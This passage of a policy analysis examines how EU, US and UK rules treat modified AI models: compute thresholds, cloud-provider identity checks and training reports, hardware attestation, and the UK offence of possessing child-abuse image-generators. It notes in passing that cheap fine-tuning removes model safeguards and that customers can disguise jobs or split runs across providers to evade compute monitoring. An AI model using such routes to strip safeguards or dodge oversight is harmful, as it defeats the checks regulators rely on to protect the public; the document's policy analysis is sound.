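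| China | Offering a service to the public | Outside |
| US export rule, rescinded | More than 10^26 operations in total, with extra training above the allowance | Outside, unless the weights went abroad |

### Whether compute is the right measure

The best argument for the EU's threshold is that it spares almost everyone who modifies a model from a provider's obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently qualify. A hospital can quickly tell that it is far below the threshold, before training anything and without paying for tests of dangerous abilities. Qwen alone reportedly has 100,000 derivatives, so no regulator could read all the paperwork if every modifier had to file some.

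The objection is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares possible criteria and finds this weakness in thresholds based on the amount of training, because removing a model's safeguards takes so little fine-tuning. People have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards, and the fine-tuning almost certainly took less than a third of the original model's compute in every case. The rule can also apply to harmless changes. A publisher could train Kimi on trillions of tokens of translated novels and cross the threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

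The paper adds that a modifier can stop just short of such a threshold. Several modifiers in a row can also stay below it without meaning to. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last model will have more than twice the compute of the first. The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means the first model or the one each company received. If it means the one each company received, none of the three is a provider. Merging models creates a similar problem, since it takes almost no compute, however different the result may be.

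Lowering the threshold would not solve the main problem. To catch a change as small as the hospital's, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by 100,000. The rule would then cover both the hospital and the person who strips out safeguards, but probably only the hospital would submit the documents. The guidelines leave the Commission some room to pursue a small but dangerous change, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the underlying test includes systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to learn of the change.

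Compute is a reasonable trigger for duties to document a model and summarise its training data, which are mostly what it brings. After heavy retraining, the original developer's documents no longer describe the model well, so buyers need new ones. Rules based on a system's purpose are better suited to preventing harm. The high-risk rules work this way, as does a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban has no compute threshold and, according to Cooley, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

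The one-third rule also relies on modifiers to calculate their compute honestly. A cloud company could check part of the calculation for modifiers who rent its chips. The European Commission allows a second way of estimating compute, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and how busy they were, and the cloud company already knows the first three.

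## The US proposal for cloud providers to report large training runs

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who used their servers to train a sufficiently powerful AI model. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, the proposal did not rely on customers to calculate whether they were covered. The reports would have covered very large training runs, but hardly any of the fine-tuning that most private users do.

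### Who would report what

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed two duties for cloud providers. The first was a know-your-customer check, borrowed from banking, that would apply no matter how little computing a customer rented. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who controlled a foreign company or owned at least a quarter of it. They would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

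Under the proposal, a hospital in Lisbon that rented one chip from an American provider would have had to prove its identity. The provider would have kept the hospital's details and certified its identity-checking procedures to the Commerce Department each year. American customers would have supplied the same details, but the provider would not have had to verify them.

The duty would have applied to any US company, including resellers, that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. Providers would have had to require the same checks of their foreign resellers. The duty would not have covered American providers' foreign subsidiaries. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition could cover "virtually any service provided over the Internet" that lets users enter information.

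Under the second duty, a provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with cyberattacks and met technical conditions that the department would set later. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished weights. A provider that wilfully broke the rules could face a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual up to 20 years in prison.

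The proposal did not set a numerical threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Commerce Department was carrying out, used 10^26 operations. The department defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, and suggested that the conditions for reporting might include the compute used to pre-train the model. Read literally, this could cover fine-tuning a model that was already above the threshold, however small the fine-tuning job. A provider would seldom know that a customer was doing this, and the list of required information did not include the base model.

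### What became of the proposal

Donald Trump ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Biden's Executive Order 14110 later added the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the training reports lost their legal basis, but the 2021 order for identity checks remained.

The department has not completed the identity checks either. It stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as "processing consultation". Among the critics, the Washington think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule could make foreign customers distrust American providers and that the government had not presented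 clear evidence it was needed.

Since then the department has concentrated on exports of the chips themselves. In January 2026 it changed how it reviews export licences for advanced chips. In February it sent the White House another rule for review, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official called the draft preliminary.

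Congress has considered bills that address the cloud more directly. One introduced in July 2023 would have banned users in China from accessing export-controlled chips through the cloud. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Both bills cover who may use American chips, not which models people modify with them.

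*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues against a blanket ban because Chinese customers would turn to other suppliers. It also points out that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The paper's scheme is narrower than the department's proposal because it would check only customers who used enough computing to train a leading model, but broader because it could include American customers.

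### What a provider can observe

Cloud companies keep detailed records to bill customers and maintain their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and interviews with providers to examine which of these records could help a regulator. The table applies its categories to the hospital that fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 on doctors' notes.

| Record | What the provider could learn | What it would still not know |
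|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The hospital's name, address and bank card, and where its staff log in from | Whether someone had supplied false details |
| Billing | The type and number of chips, and the hours rented | What the chips were doing |
| Power use and network traffic | When the machines were busy, and how much data passed between them or came from outside | What the data contained |
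| Readings from the chips | How heavily the job used processors and memory | Which model it was using |
| Code, data and settings | The base model, the notes and probably the purpose | Providers do not normally inspect these |

The first four kinds of record can be enough to recognise the training of a leading model. Such a run keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy for weeks. The machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A public chatbot, by contrast, receives questions and returns answers over the internet all day.

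Researchers have trained software to sort computing jobs by such patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, the software distinguished between ten model designs used in AI jobs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the software could be less accurate on jobs from a cloud company's real customers. A customer could also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

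None of these records would reliably identify the base model. A provider might notice several hundred gigabytes arriving from a model repository, but the hospital could have uploaded the file from its own machines. The records also wouldn't show whether the training data was doctors' notes or examples chosen to remove a model's safeguards. Fireworks knew which model Cursor was training because it was running copies of that model for Cursor, but a company that only rents out machines doesn't run its customers' models for them.

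### Thirteen hours on one chip

The hospital's fine-tuning takes about 1.9 × 10^19 operations, as calculated for the EU rule. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the time needed is

1.9 × 10^19 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 47,500 seconds

or about 13 hours. This rate is a little slower than the one in the European Commission's example, which gave 11 hours. If 64 chips shared the work perfectly, they would finish in about 12 minutes. Either way, the provider would bill for 13 chip-hours.

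| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 1.9 × 10^19 | 13 | A small fraction of one |
| A third of the compute used for Kimi K2.5 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.3 million | About 600 |
| Cursor's own training for Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 12 million | About 5,500 |
| The threshold in Biden's order | 10^26 | 69 million | About 32,000 |

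Heim and colleagues estimate the last figure at around 60,000 chips, using more cautious assumptions about performance. On either estimate, the hospital would have to repeat its job five million times to reach the threshold.

Cursor's training is a more surprising omission. It was large enough for any cloud company to notice, yet it used only about a sixth of the computing power set as the American threshold. The proposal would not have required a report on the training at any size, because Cursor's developer, Anysphere, is an American company.

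Egan and Heim expect few customers to fall just below a threshold for leading models, because most use far less computing power or far more. They suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. These warnings would help with a company planning a very large run, but the hospital would never trigger one.

### What a lower threshold would cost

To include the hospital, the department could lower the threshold to 10^19 operations. One chip performs that many in about seven hours, so nearly any customer who rented a chip for a working day would exceed the threshold, whether they were fine-tuning a model, running one or simulating the weather. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the hospital could also use its 13 chip-hours to process 300 million tokens without any training.

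The provider would then have to sort training from everything else. Suppose its customers run 100,000 jobs above the new threshold each month. Of these, 10,000 are fine-tuning, and ten of those are meant to remove a model's safeguards. If the sorting software is wrong 5% of the time, it correctly flags 9,500 fine-tuning jobs and wrongly flags 4,500 others. The department would receive 14,000 reports, almost a third of them mistaken, to find at most ten attempts to remove safeguards. Better software could eliminate the mistaken reports, but the department would still receive 10,000 correct ones, with nothing to show which ten jobs were meant to remove safeguards.

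These figures are invented, but Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be too high even for the largest runs, where an investigator could question each customer individually. Egan and Heim reject a threshold low enough to cover every model because it would produce too much information to be useful. They accept that their scheme would therefore miss some dangerous models, including specialised ones that could help design chemical weapons.

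Banking gives an idea of what reporting could cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Bank customers also learned to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Someone training a large model could likewise divide the work among several cloud companies, and competition law may limit how much those companies can compare records. People who fine-tune models on a small scale would not need to divide their work unless the threshold were lowered enough to cover it.

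Lowering the threshold would also expose many more people to monitoring. To distinguish the hospital's job from a harmful one, the provider would have to inspect the training data, in this case patients' notes. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, warns that forcing providers to decrypt customer data, or to build a way to do so, would raise constitutional problems in the United States and revive the dispute over encryption "backdoors". Reports based on billing records avoid most of that intrusion, but only because they contain little about what customers are doing.

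### Proof from the hardware

Researchers hope to use the chips to reveal selected facts about a job without exposing the data. Many recent data-centre processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run software in a protected area that the cloud company can't read. The hardware can also issue a signed statement about what is running there, a process called attestation. The customer chooses what to disclose, and a regulator checks the signature.

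In principle, the hospital could use this to prove which model it had modified. The hardware would record digital fingerprints of the original weights at the start of the job and the new weights at the end, and a regulator could match the first fingerprint to the published file for Kimi K2.5. The AI bill of materials that the House committee chairs recommended relies on each modifier to name the base model truthfully. A hardware record would solve that problem, though it would not show whether the new model was safe.

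In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial data centres, and that researchers had explored them less for training than for auditing finished models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on a 2025 design by Petrie and colleagues, proposes that chips keep attested logs of training runs and limit the computing available to any job without attestation. Such a limit could work on a privately owned machine as well as in the cloud. But this is a policy proposal, and the paper acknowledges that older chips and large-scale attestation would be difficult to handle.

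The evidence for using data-centre records also covers only certain jobs. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably detect large-scale training and large-scale use of finished models, but they don't say the same of small fine-tuning jobs. The 95% result was for telling model designs apart, not for telling fine-tuning from other work. Even a provider that correctly recognised a finished model in use couldn't tell from those records whether it was Kimi, Qwen or a modified version of either.

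### Many chips, private machines and foreign clouds

The case for reporting by cloud companies is strongest for changes as large as Cursor's. Few organisations own 5,500 suitable chips linked closely enough to work on one model. Egan and Heim note that customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider knows about the project before it begins. It can check the customer beforehand and stop the work later if necessary. After an incident, investigators could use its records to find out who had been training a large model.

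Large-scale use is harder to define. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries took 3,000 tokens and its model used as many active parameters as Kimi, the work would need fewer than two chips at the rate used above. Chips often run less efficiently when they answer requests, but even at a tenth of that rate, 14 would be enough. The summaries affect a great many customers, yet to a cloud company they would look like a modest order. By the same calculation, a service that processed a trillion tokens a day would need between 1,900 and 19,000 chips. A cloud company could easily notice that service, but the Commerce Department's proposal covered only training.

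Organisations that own their machines leave no rental record. Biden's order separately required the largest of them to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at top speed. The hospital could fine-tune Kimi on a small cluster of its own, and a company could train on several thousand chips, without approaching that limit. The requirement ended with the order.

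A customer could also rent from a provider outside the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count that found AI-capable chips in public cloud regions (areas where providers group their data centres) in 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. American companies own some of those foreign regions, but the proposal excluded their foreign subsidiaries. A stricter American rule could therefore lead some customers to switch to providers that don't have to report them, including ordinary customers who didn't want to hand over their details.

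Export controls are meant to limit how many advanced chips reach foreign providers that the US government distrusts, but smugglers get some through. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be more than 5,000 chips, nearly enough to repeat Cursor's training for Composer 2 in 90 days without using an American cloud company.

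## The UK offence of possessing an image model made for child abuse material

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess an AI model that someone has made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. A person can commit the offence without sharing the model or producing any images. It therefore covers private copies, including models modified on a home computer, where a cloud company has nothing to report. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but the offence was not yet in force on 25 August.

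### What the law prohibits

The Act calls such a model a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator" and defines it as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" CSA images. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the definition covers both a file of weights and a website that runs the model for customers.

It will be an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image model made for child abuse material. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must register with the police as a sex offender. The law also applies to British nationals and companies abroad. Scotland's version covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the versions for the rest of the UK also cover drawings and other prohibited images.

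A person charged with possession has a defence if someone sent them the model unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing or supplying a model also has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people acting to prevent or investigate crime. A company that stores users' files, such as a model repository, commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and promptly removes it once it finds out.

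Under the Act's commencement rules, ministers decide when the offence starts, and Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only certain parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. The official text still listed this offence as "prospective" on 25 August, so prosecutors could not have used it by then. Ministers have since started other parts. Powell's *MOJ circular* describes a November circular that announced child abduction and pornography offences, but it is unconfirmed whether the image-generator offence has also begun, and no later case is known. Someone who adapted a model before the start date could still be guilty of possession if they kept it afterwards.

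### The gap between the images and the model

It was already illegal in the UK to make, possess or distribute AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but a model fine-tuned to produce them was legal, according to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Police who found such a model but no images therefore could not charge its owner with possessing it.

The factsheet describes offenders adapting off-the-shelf models, in some cases to depict a particular child, and selling the results at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, has identified adapted models that reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. Anyone who has one of these models can keep producing new images of the victim, so removing the existing images does not end the harm.

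In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF reported finding 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose much faster, from 13 (inferred from the government's percentage) to 3,443. If the total includes those videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, which fits the IWF analysts' impression that offenders may have moved from images to video. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found more AI-generated images than in all of 2025.

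The IWF explains in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that these counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The charity thinks the spread of open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise. An image alone does not show whether its maker used a hosted service or a private copy of a model. Images that someone makes offline and keeps on their own computer will not appear in the figures.

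### How police could find a model

The offence does not have its own search power. In many cases police would probably find the model while examining a computer they had seized for another reason, such as an investigation into abuse or illegal images. Once the offence is in force, evidence that someone has such a model should help police justify a search before they have found any images.

Police have more opportunities to find a model when it is sold or exchanged. The factsheet cites an official assessment that networking between offenders almost certainly underpins the vast majority of online child sexual abuse offending. An undercover officer could pose as a buyer, and the defence for investigating crime would allow the officer to accept the model as evidence. The seller's messages and payments could then lead police to other buyers. Police may also hear from a relative, computer repairer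 or repository user who has come across a suspicious file.

The Act also allows border officers to require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse material. Software then checks the device against a police database of known images, which takes about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. They obtained useful intelligence from 70% of them, and a third of that intelligence, from about ten devices, was relevant to child protection. The factsheet does not explain how officers chose the travellers, so the result can't be used to estimate how many travellers carry such material.

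The government acknowledges that this scan cannot recognise material missing from the database. It would therefore miss newly generated images, and it does not look for models. It might still lead officers to a model if a known image on the same device resulted in an arrest and a full examination. Refusing without reasonable cause to unlock a device can also lead to its seizure and a full forensic download.

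### Permission to test

The ban on making child abuse images also hindered efforts to prevent them. To test whether a new image model can produce such images, a developer has to try to generate them, and if the safeguards fail, the test itself produces an illegal image. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk. They could not find out when their safeguards failed or confirm that a fix had worked. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* adds that, without testing, images could be removed only after someone had made and shared them.

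The original bill would have allowed testing only to investigate suspected image-generators. In November 2025 the government proposed a wider power, which the Home Office minister Lord Hanson introduced in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). It would let authorised organisations also check whether an ordinary model might be misused, and test for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said the change "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release (Greenberg, *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*).

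The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only after ministers have written regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and ministers have authorised that tester. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees to recover their costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

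Testing is especially useful before an open-weight release, while the developer can still hold the model back. But a good result applies only to the version tested, not to copies that people later modify.

### Proving what a model is for

A general image model may be able to produce illegal images even though nobody designed it to. The law on testing distinguishes whether someone made or adapted a technology for prohibited material from whether people could use it that way, and only the first determines whether a model is a CSA image-generator. Running the model could show what it can produce, but prosecutors would usually need other evidence of its purpose.

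That evidence would be plain if, for example, a seller had advertised the model for making abuse images or its owner had discussed the purpose in messages. A model adapted for legal adult pornography would be harder to judge if it could also produce images of children. A provenance test could identify the base model and confirm that someone had changed it, but would not reveal why. The court would have to infer the purpose from the training data, any description of the model and what its owner had done with it.

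The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets offenders who optimise models specifically to create abuse images. The word "specifically" appears in the factsheet but not in the offence. The ordinary meaning of "made or adapted for use" still supports the government's reading, since a company that builds a general image model has not made it to produce abuse images. The reference to "facilitating" their creation is more open to argument, especially for tools that perform only part of the process.

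### Researchers without a general defence

Although the government supports testing, academics who study these models have limited protection. The Act also creates a Scottish offence of possessing guidance on abusing children or creating child abuse images, with a defence for anyone who can prove a legitimate reason for having it. The image-generator offence has no such defence. A researcher who was charged could argue that the work was meant to prevent crime, but would have to prove it. Getting ministers' permission beforehand would be safer, once regulations make that possible.

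The Home Office defends this control on the grounds that the underlying crimes are serious and an authorised tester might ignore safety conditions. It also argues that regulations can keep up with the technology more easily than an Act can. These are good reasons to restrict access to these models. But a fee and an approval process could deter a small university team more than a large AI company, and the government chooses who may do the research. A published timetable for decisions and lower fees for non-profit researchers would reduce that problem without creating a broad exemption that offenders could exploit.

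### The cost of looking for models

To find private copies routinely, the police would have to search the devices of people they had no reason to suspect. Suppose one device in 50,000 contained a prohibited model, and scanning software wrongly flagged one clean device in 1,000. A scan of 10 million devices would find at most 200 prohibited models and wrongly flag about 10,000 clean devices. These numbers are invented, but real cases are so rare that false alarms would outnumber them, as with reports on small cloud jobs.

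Officers would also have to investigate each alarm. They might have to examine a person's private images and messages to establish what a model was for, which is much more intrusive than matching a file against a list. A list of known prohibited models could identify exact copies with fewer mistakes, but it would not include a version that someone had fine-tuned privately.

The government has not proposed routine searches for models. To address privacy concerns, it limits the border power to customs officers who have reasonable suspicion. The scan does not copy the traveller's files, and it alerts the officer to a match without displaying the image. These limits make the power easier to justify, but they also mean it will not reveal most private copies. The government has in effect accepted that many owners will go undetected unless something else draws attention to them.

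The offence can still be useful within those limits. It allows the police to act against someone who has such a model without first proving that the person made any images, and it makes selling one much riskier. Unlike Meta, whose licence for Llama could not stop ChatBIT, the police can search premises and seize computers. Deterrence is harder to predict. A seller has to deal with strangers who may be police officers, whereas someone who adapts a model alone may think discovery unlikely, however long the sentence.

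### Models with a less obvious purpose

The same Act treats tools that generate fake intimate images of adults differently. In October 2026, the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, its police guidance on that offence.

| | Child abuse image-generators | Generators of fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying | An offence | An offence |
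| Possession alone | An offence | Not an offence under this provision |
| Test of purpose | Whether someone made or adapted it for such images | Whether a reasonable person would think so, given all the circumstances |
| Defence for taking precautions | None | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

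The difference is sensible. Hardly anyone outside policing, research and safety testing has a lawful reason to keep a model adapted for child abuse images, so banning possession threatens few innocent owners. Adults can consent to intimate images, so the purpose of a general tool is less clear.

Text models with weakened safeguards have many more lawful uses. A security specialist may want one that answers questions about malware, and a novelist may want one that will write violent scenes. The hospital in the earlier examples could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on doctors' notes. If the law banned possession of any model capable of serious harm, all three could become offenders, and the police would have to decide which cases mattered.

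In a Savanta poll that the IWF published in March 2026, 82% of UK adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Another part of the Act lets ministers extend online safety duties to AI services. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament. But the Act defines an AI service as an internet service, so those duties would not cover a model running offline. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material covers two situations involving AI providers, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer by INHOPE, an association of reporting hotlines.

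The offence on intimate images is the better precedent for models adapted for fraud or cyberattacks. A law could punish people who make or supply a model for a clearly criminal purpose, and prosecutors could use their advertisements and dealings with customers as evidence. It would not affect lawful owners, but someone who modified a model privately and told nobody its purpose would still be very hard to find or prosecute.
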